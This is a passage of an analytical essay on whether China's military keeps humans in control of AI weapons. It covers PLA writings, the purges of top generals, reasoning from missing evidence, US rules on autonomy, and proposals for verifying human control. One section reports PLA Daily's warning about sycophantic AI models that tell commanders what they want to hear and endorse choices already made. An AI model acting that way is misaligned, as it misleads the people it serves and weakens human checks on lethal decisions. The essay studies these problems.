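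Some of the writers point out that AI cannot make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants, and others mention the difficulty of separating military from civilian ships in crowded waters. Bresnick reports that they list civilian deaths among the dangers of untrustworthy AI, together with unwanted wars, escalation, attacks on their own side and ineffectiveness. A writer worried about all of these dangers would want AI that makes fewer mistakes. Clear evidence of legal concern would be an article whose writer wanted to hold back an accurate weapon because of the civilians near its target, but Bresnick describes none.

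Bresnick was not looking for one, though. The search paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so it would have missed articles on the law of armed conflict that did not use those terms. The analysis concentrated on technical obstacles. Some of the 59 articles cover moral and legal questions, but Bresnick does not report how many.

These writers mostly propose technical remedies, such as more data, common standards and better testing. Some want more autonomy where jamming or poor links make remote control difficult. This is to be expected, because they object to unreliable equipment, and an unreliable radio link is a reason to depend less on a remote operator.

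The newest of the articles dates from December 2022, and AI has improved enormously since then. If distrust of AI were the only reason for human control, PLA writers should by now be asking for less human control. Lim's counts of PLA Daily articles suggest that they are not doing so for command. The evidence is different for individual attacks. The Type 1130 ship gun can already fire without anyone approving each shot, and the makers of drone swarms advertise how many aircraft one person can manage.

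Party control and distrust of machines would together produce roughly this pattern, in which humans keep firm authority over operations but play a shrinking part in each attack. Legal concern could also explain some of it, since the ship gun puts few civilians at risk. The swarms are harder to explain this way, because their developers have not publicly shown any way for an operator to check for civilians around dozens of targets.

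### AI that agrees with the commander

Better software has also given the PLA new reasons to distrust AI. On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper called this a "severe threat" at a time when the military relies more on automated systems. PLA Daily blamed developers' training methods and the human feedback they use. A sycophantic model can reinforce prejudices, leave out alternatives and endorse a choice the commander has already made.

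A commander who is convinced that a hospital compound hides an enemy headquarters might ask an AI model to assess the evidence. If the model is sycophantic, its assessment might emphasize the radio masts and play down the ambulances, and the commander might then approve the strike. A person would have made the final decision, as PLA Daily has demanded for years, but his approval would be a very weak check because the assessment he relied on was a version of his own opinion.

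The newspaper did connect sycophancy with harm to civilians, writing that it makes collateral damage more likely, along with losses and tactical and strategic miscalculation. In Liu's account, though, the concern is mostly with the quality of command, and the law of armed conflict does not appear, so the warning is mainly evidence of distrust.

It also weakens the forecast that human approval will fade as AI improves. The writers Bresnick reviewed complained that AI could hardly reason or handle abstract ideas. Four years later, PLA Daily was worried about models that produce overly persuasive arguments for whatever the user already believes. Distrust may therefore continue after any particular technical fault is fixed. This danger is not specific to a party army. Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) describes work by Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in the Netherlands, who saw it as a danger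 for armed forces in general and recommended better design and training. The Dutch army was developing its own chatbot at the time.

### When leaders distrust the officers too

The comparison so far has been between a machine and a competent, loyal officer, but China's leaders may not think they have enough such officers. Probasco and colleagues wrote that the PLA sees decision support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. In a Foreign Affairs article, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul went further, arguing that China's political and military leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm it. The PLA might then be tempted to use such systems as alternatives to "its weak, inexperienced officer corps".

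The PLA's lack of combat experience is less controversial. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025), from the American think tank FPRI, describes how China has turned to war games and predictive models to make up for it. Software used this way trains officers and doesn't have to replace them.

AI might also appeal to the party as a remedy for disloyalty. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggested that if corruption continued among senior officers, the leadership could seek AI-enabled command to bypass those it could not rely on. Nouwens considered such systems a distant prospect because of bias, unreliable software, political risk and a shortage of trustworthy data.

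The leadership's distrust became very public three months later, on 24 January 2026, when China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Their removal left two of the commission's seven members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

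Lim argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's doubt about his army's competence. Xi has removed the experienced commanders and may be betting that machines can make up for their loss. If so, Lim concludes, the leadership is imposing this idea on a military that has spent years arguing that machines can't.

Events since August 2026 fit the part of the argument about the purges. Lim wrote that month that Xi could, if he wanted to, fill the commission's empty seats at a single plenary session of the Central Committee. In September China announced that it had removed the two generals. *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes their removal to allegations of disloyalty and corruption. The party's top leaders then met for four days in late October. *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026) reports that they promoted Zhang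 Shengmin to the Politburo and confirmed the earlier purges, but it mentions no new members of the commission, where Zhang was still the only general.

Xi has been appointing commanders at lower levels. *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, describes newly promoted full generals taking charge of key commands in August, while many other senior posts appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders. Xi would have less reason to promote commanders if he meant to do without them.

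The link between the purges and AI is still an inference, because no published order or speech shows Xi choosing software out of distrust for his generals. CSET's main collection of tenders dates from 2023 and 2024, so the fall of these two men cannot have created the demand they record, though earlier purges might have contributed. The United States also buys decision support systems, without removing most of its high command. The purges do show how much the party cares about who holds military authority, and that it will accept damage to its own forces to keep control of them. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports concern about readiness, especially over Taiwan.

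The purges also support the prediction that party control keeps authority at the top. Lim offers two explanations for the commission's empty seats. One is that Xi accepts the harm to readiness in exchange for political reliability. The other, which fits the prediction, is that the commission has become largely ceremonial because operational authority now runs through Xi and his personal staff. Decision support systems could reinforce this. Probasco and colleagues point out that these systems can centralise command, for example by letting a distant headquarters coordinate many weapons at once. A commander there could pick a target and send the order straight to a launcher, leaving the officer on the spot only to pass it on. A human would still be in the loop, but several hundred kilometres from anyone who could see the target area.

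Centralisation also has drawbacks for the PLA. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick thinks it may limit how well the PLA can use decision support. A quick answer is of little use to an officer who then has to wait for permission to act on it. The PLA's dual command may add to the delay. Larry Wortzel, a former American military attaché in Beijing, says that political commissars, the party's officers in military units, share equal power with commanders, and that AI weapons will make this arrangement work worse (Washington Times, 2025).

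Frightened officers would also give AI systems poor information. Lim observes that an officer who has watched superiors disappear has a reason to overstate the unit's readiness, and a planning system that draws on such reports will repeat the exaggeration and make it look precise. Systems that work from sensor data, such as software that finds ships, are much less exposed to this problem. A sycophantic model would make it worse, because Xi would get the same good news from his staff and from the computer. He might then have as much reason to distrust the planning software as the people it was supposed to replace.

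Officers also have a professional interest in defending human command, apart from any concern about law, the party or faulty software. Lim notes that defending the commander's prerogatives also protects the standing of the officer corps against encroachment by algorithms or politicians. Some PLA Daily articles may reflect this interest more than any of the other motives.

### Does the motive matter to civilians?

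One could object that sorting motives is a waste of effort. A Chinese officer could sincerely want to spare civilians, obey the party and avoid errors from a bad algorithm, all at once. Civilians on a bus are also equally safe whether the officer cancels a strike to comply with the law or only because the software mistook the bus for a launcher.

Political and technical caution would prevent much of what worries critics of autonomous weapons, including accidents and unplanned escalation, nearly as well as legal scruples would. A party that insists on approving the first shot in the Taiwan Strait will not want a drone that opens fire on its own, and this would spare a ferry that such a drone would have hit. Waiting for permission also leaves time for someone to notice a mistake. Distrust of machines protects civilians when a machine is likely to mistake them for soldiers.

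The reasons for keeping humans in control can lead to different decisions when an order is unlawful. Suppose that during a blockade the leadership orders drones to sink every vessel leaving a port, including ferries and fishing boats with no military purpose. An officer who is there to catch the software's errors would find none, because it identifies the vessels correctly, and one who is there to enforce the party's control would have no objection, because the order comes from the highest authority. Only an officer who is there to apply the law would have a reason to stop the attack, so human control could work as the party intended and still allow the civilians to be killed.

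A lawful order can also lead to an unlawful attack. If refugees reach a bridge after headquarters has approved its destruction, the duty of precautions may require the attacker to call off the strike. Someone near the scene or watching the drone's camera is most likely to see them. But if only headquarters may change the plan and the link is down, that person cannot stop the strike. A rule that weapons hold fire until headquarters confirms would save the refugees even with the link down. The party's desire for control is compatible with either rule, and the PLA's choice between them would matter more to the people on the bridge than who holds authority in principle.

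If the military keeps humans in control because it distrusts machines, that safeguard may also be temporary, lasting in each task only until the software passes its tests. Where the reason is party control, the safeguard depends on whether the party trusts its officers more than its machines. An officer can hesitate, or refuse to fire on a ferry, and a leadership that wants obedience may see this as a reason to prefer machines.

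## How far open sources can settle the question

Outsiders have found no published Chinese procedure for reviewing AI weapons, no tender that requires a person to approve an attack, and no PLA course on overruling a machine. The lack of such findings is strong evidence that the PLA has no such safeguards if it would normally publicise them, but proves very little if it would keep them secret.

### What finding nothing can prove

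The numbers in this example are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If 50 of 100 secretive militaries have a serious system for reviewing AI weapons and the other 50 have none, then before looking we would give each military even odds of having one. If those with a system hide it 90 per cent of the time, 45 of the 50 systems stay hidden.

A researcher who finds nothing could be looking at one of the 45 militaries whose system the search missed or at one of the 50 that have no system. The probability that a system exists is therefore 45 out of 95, or about 47 per cent, only three percentage points lower than before the search.

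Now suppose the 100 militaries are more open, and those with a review system hide it only 20 per cent of the time. Ten systems stay hidden, so a researcher would find nothing at 60 militaries, ten of which have a system. If the researcher finds nothing, the probability that the military has a system falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent.

Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a system exists, and *h* the chance that an existing system would stay hidden. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a system exists becomes *ph* / (*ph* + 1 − *p*). The table shows the result for a reader who starts at 50 per cent and for a sceptic who starts at 20 per cent.

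| Chance that an existing system stays hidden | Reader who starts at 50% ends at | Sceptic who starts at 20% ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 18% |
| 60% | 38% | 13% |
| 20% | 17% | 5% |

In the top row, both readers' beliefs barely change, so any disagreement they have about the PLA afterwards comes mostly from what they believed before anyone searched.

Which row applies depends on what is missing. Any country would probably hide a lawyer's conclusion about a new missile, so the top row fits that case. A general procedure for reviewing weapons reveals much less, and several states have published theirs, so the middle row may better fit China's silence about which office reviews its weapons.

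Finding nothing in several sources is stronger evidence that no system exists if the sources are independent. Suppose the probability that a system exists starts at 50 per cent, and a researcher searches ten sources, each with a 10 per cent chance of revealing a real system. If the sources are independent, finding nothing in all ten lowers the probability to about 26 per cent. But if a single secrecy order kept the subject out of all ten, searching the other nine would add nothing to searching the first, and the probability would fall only to about 47 per cent. China's white papers and military newspaper are close to this second case, because the same party controls both. Tenders come from many separate buyers, so finding nothing in them is somewhat more independent evidence.

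The studies of PLA tenders and legal training also provide little evidence that these safeguards are absent, because they were not designed to look for them. They would probably have reported none even if the safeguards existed.

The same reasoning applies to China's claims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government with good AI ethics courses would advertise them 80 per cent of the time, and one with worthless courses would do so 60 per cent of the time. The white paper's sentence about ethics education would raise the probability of good courses only from 50 to 57 per cent. A published syllabus would raise it much more, because it is harder to fake.

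### How the record loses and distorts evidence

Some documents never become public. The Central Military Commission did not publish its 2015 decision on running the military according to law, and its 2025 rules on weapons research cover confidentiality. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a study of 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020, found that Chinese specialists worried about their advances in AI spreading abroad and had taken steps to secure information. A rule about who approves an attack could easily stay secret along with the weapon's technical details.

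Some documents are also no longer online. Probasco and colleagues give no citations for the PLA tenders they quote, because the tenders are offline and their contents are sensitive, but they invite readers with questions to contact them. The tenders may have expired, or someone may have removed them. Either way, an outsider cannot check whether the request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft also included a sentence about who approves an attack.

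PLA journals are still available, but not to everyone. In the podcast *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), Bresnick said that most of the articles he studied are very hard to find on the open internet. He reached them through a subscription to CNKI, a Chinese database of academic papers. Researchers without such access have to rely more on newspapers and state television, which carry much less of the technical argument. If CNKI closed to foreigners, outsiders could no longer read these articles there and might wrongly conclude that Chinese specialists had stopped worrying about AI.

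Translation loses further information. Readers of the study by Probasco and colleagues see the tenders only in English. One tender mentions "human or agent scheduling", and how to read this depends largely on whether the Chinese word for "agent" could mean anything other than a program. Nobody outside the research team can easily check this.

A claim can change in retelling even when the translation is accurate. Chinese television described how many drones one person "can control", and an American report then said that one soldier had controlled that many.

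Readers can also mistake individual writers' views for policy. A blog reposted the PLA Daily warning about humanoid robots under a headline beginning "China Warns", although nobody has shown that the PLA adopted the three writers' recommendations.

Mistakes can make China look worse as well as better. Bresnick began his study partly because people in Washington kept telling him that China cared less than the United States about the risks of military AI. When he asked for evidence, nobody gave him an official document or authoritative research supporting the claim. He also recalled an unsourced claim circulating in Washington that China spent a total of $100 billion a year on AI. CSET's estimate was closer to $10 billion.

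### Which Chinese sources are good for what

CSET's study of the 58 articles advises against relying only on the most senior sources to avoid these mistakes. It accepts that leaders' statements and official plans deserve attention, but calls high-level plans "poor indicators of AI development in practice" and notes that critics may dismiss public statements as "cheap talk". It recommends also reading what is written by the officers, engineers and academics who work on the technology day to day.

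Those specialists know more about how the weapons work but have less power to decide how the PLA uses them, so it makes sense to rank sources separately for each question.

| Source | What it can establish | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Order or regulation of the Central Military Commission | What units must do | Assuming that they do it |
| White paper or leader's speech | What the leadership wants others to believe or pursue | Reading a general phrase as a design rule |
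| PLA Daily | What the PLA permits and, over years, what it endorses | Treating one signed article as policy |
| Article by PLA engineers | What specialists are trying and what worries them | Assuming that their proposal reached a weapon |
| Tender | What one buyer wanted | Assuming that a unit now uses it |
| State television footage | That the hardware exists and can do something once | Inferring the rules for using it |

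Years of PLA Daily articles are better evidence than an engineer's paper on whether the PLA has told its commanders to keep the final decision. The engineer's paper is more useful for learning whether a drone can keep searching after it loses its signal, but neither source shows what a brigade would do in a war.

The strongest case would combine sources that different people produced for different purposes. For example, a regulation might require an operator to see each target, a tender might specify a screen that displays the targets, and an exercise report might describe an operator rejecting one. A propagandist could invent any one of these, but would find it much harder to make all three agree.

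### The setting that a photograph cannot show

Even a complete archive of photographs and parade footage would not show the most important fact about an AI weapon, which is how its software is configured. Suppose the attack drone from the earlier example has three software settings: whether an operator must approve each target, whether the drone attacks or aborts if the operator does not answer within ten seconds, and whether it returns home or continues when the radio link fails.

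These settings allow eight combinations. In the most cautious one, the drone attacks only after a person approves and otherwise flies home. In the least cautious, it attacks without approval and keeps going if it loses contact. The drone looks the same either way, and a technician could change the settings in seconds. An army could show foreign visitors the cautious version, then send different settings to every drone just before a war.

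Older arms control agreements often limited things that inspectors or satellites could count, such as missile silos, but a satellite can't see the settings in a drone's software. An inspector allowed to read the software on one drone would still need to know that the other drones run the same version and will still be running it next month. The owner would also have good reason to refuse the inspection, because the software could show an enemy how to fool the drone.

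*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that existing rules do not distinguish AI-powered weapons from conventional autonomous ones. The distinction matters because an inspector can take apart an old naval mine and see what sets it off. In a neural network, the equivalent of the trigger is spread over millions of numbers that even the engineers who trained it may be unable to interpret.

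Photographs of hardware can still sometimes disprove a claim of human control, though they cannot confirm one. No one can order a drone without a radio receiver to stop, and one person in a single-seat command vehicle cannot consider hundreds of targets separately within a minute.

War would provide better evidence. Defenders could examine the memory of a captured drone, or jam the link and see whether the remaining drones still attacked new targets. PLA drones that did so would not fit China's own description of an acceptable weapon. But this evidence would come only after people had died, and it might apply to only one version of the software.

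### The same standard for the United States

Critics often compare Chinese secrecy with American openness. The United States publishes its rules. The Department of Defense issued the main one, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), its requirements include testing, training in "realistic operational conditions" and controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons.

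The Department of Defense, in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, said it was committed to being a "transparent global leader" in such policies. It has been less open about how it applies them. Nine months after the revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was staying quiet about its reviews of these weapons. Outsiders could read who had to approve a weapon, but not which weapons had passed or failed review.

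The rule also leaves a lot of room for interpretation because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to Xiaodon Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having policies but called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

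On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to rewrite the directive. The changes were meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The directive is also to be reviewed every year to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). This is close to the Chinese white paper's aim of preventing unauthorised actions.

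No revised directive appears to be public three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without releasing it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants stricter rules. According to Liang, the committee's draft defence bill would require that operators can supervise and stop the weapons, and that the weapons record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would also set up a collection of reports on failures and near misses. But it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill, and the Pentagon's budget request proposed a two-thirds cut in funding for the office that would oversee the testing.

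Outsiders can follow all of this because Americans argue about the rules in public. Gallego demanded to know how the Pentagon would protect civilians under a hurried revision. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. Internal documents also reach the press. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo about a command that the defence secretary had proposed only two months earlier. There is no known public dispute between the PLA and a Chinese supplier like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

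But an outsider still could not verify how an American crew uses a particular weapon. American drones have the same software problem as Chinese ones, and the directive does not show whether the approval setting was on during a strike or how long the operator looked at the target.

The comparison therefore supports some criticisms of China and weakens others. It supports the demand that China publish a military rule on autonomous weapons and name the office that applies it. The United States has had a published rule since 2012 without revealing how its weapons recognise targets. Publishing a rule also lets critics compare the old text with the new one and see whether a government has weakened it.

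The United States' public rules don't show that its practice is more careful than China's. Both countries keep the results of their reviews secret, so the high chance of concealment used in the earlier calculation may apply to Washington as well as Beijing. Outsiders can't inspect either military's records of attacks, so this secrecy should count against both. On paper, China's statement that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time is in one respect stricter than the American requirement for "appropriate" judgement.

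Foreigners can reach the wrong conclusion even when a country is open. CSET's study found that Chinese specialists tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment.

### Proposals for showing human control

In 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in general terms that people should stay in charge of military AI. After the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said their understanding was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

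An army could hardly break such a promise, because launching a major operation involves thousands of people, even if none of them approves the individual attacks that follow. A useful pledge would have to specify which decisions a person makes and what information that person must see before deciding.

The leaders had already agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan notes that these arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Lonergan suggests judging them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They could serve that purpose without revealing how any weapon works.

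More detailed ideas come from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. In September 2026 it produced Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, with proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises them:

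- Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure.
- Jiang wants a ban on AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems.
- Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

The shared definition would address a weakness in the official statements, which Jiang points out is that two countries can use identical words to justify very different degrees of autonomy. A definition could state, for example, that an operator must see each target and have enough time to reject it. Progress has been slow. The two teams have published parallel American and Chinese lists of terms since 2024, in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind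 Trust* (2025) reported that they had not agreed on a common list. The Chinese side had begun to define meaningful human control, which the American list did not include. A definition would give inspectors a standard, but even a perfect one would not give them a way to check whether a military met it.

Limits on attacking nuclear command systems would be just as hard to verify. Sisson acknowledges that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether an AI had malfunctioned or a government had ordered the attack. A hotline could let one side quickly explain that an operation was an accident. The two militaries already have a crisis hotline, but Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned its usefulness because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk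 to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. A hotline for AI incidents could fail for the same reason. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, is also cautious about how much the two militaries will disclose. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun suggests extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, but expects little transparency soon because the weapons are so sensitive and China and the United States trust each other so little. Sun advises the two countries to build on agreed principles first and not rush into detailed military talks. This may be realistic, but it would postpone the disclosures that could show whether either country follows the principles.

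Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, has suggested a pause on crossing dangerous technical thresholds, which scientists would define. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that he considers a global convention unrealistic for now. A pause would also be hard to verify, since a military could cross a threshold by developing software in a laboratory, without building anything a satellite could see.

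A more technical method could provide stronger proof while revealing less. Every drone could record each attack in a file containing the picture of the target, the operator's decision and how long the operator took. A standard program could turn each file into a short string of characters called a cryptographic hash. Any change to the file would produce a different string, and nobody could reconstruct the file from the string. China could regularly give the strings to another government or a neutral body while keeping the files secret. If a strike later killed civilians, China could release only that file, and the recipient could check that it still matched its string.

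A match would prove that nobody had altered the file since China handed over the string, but not that the file was accurate to begin with, because the software could record an approval that nobody gave. China could also refuse to open the file, or leave out embarrassing attacks. The method would therefore work best for attacks that both sides already know about, where a missing string would be hard to explain.
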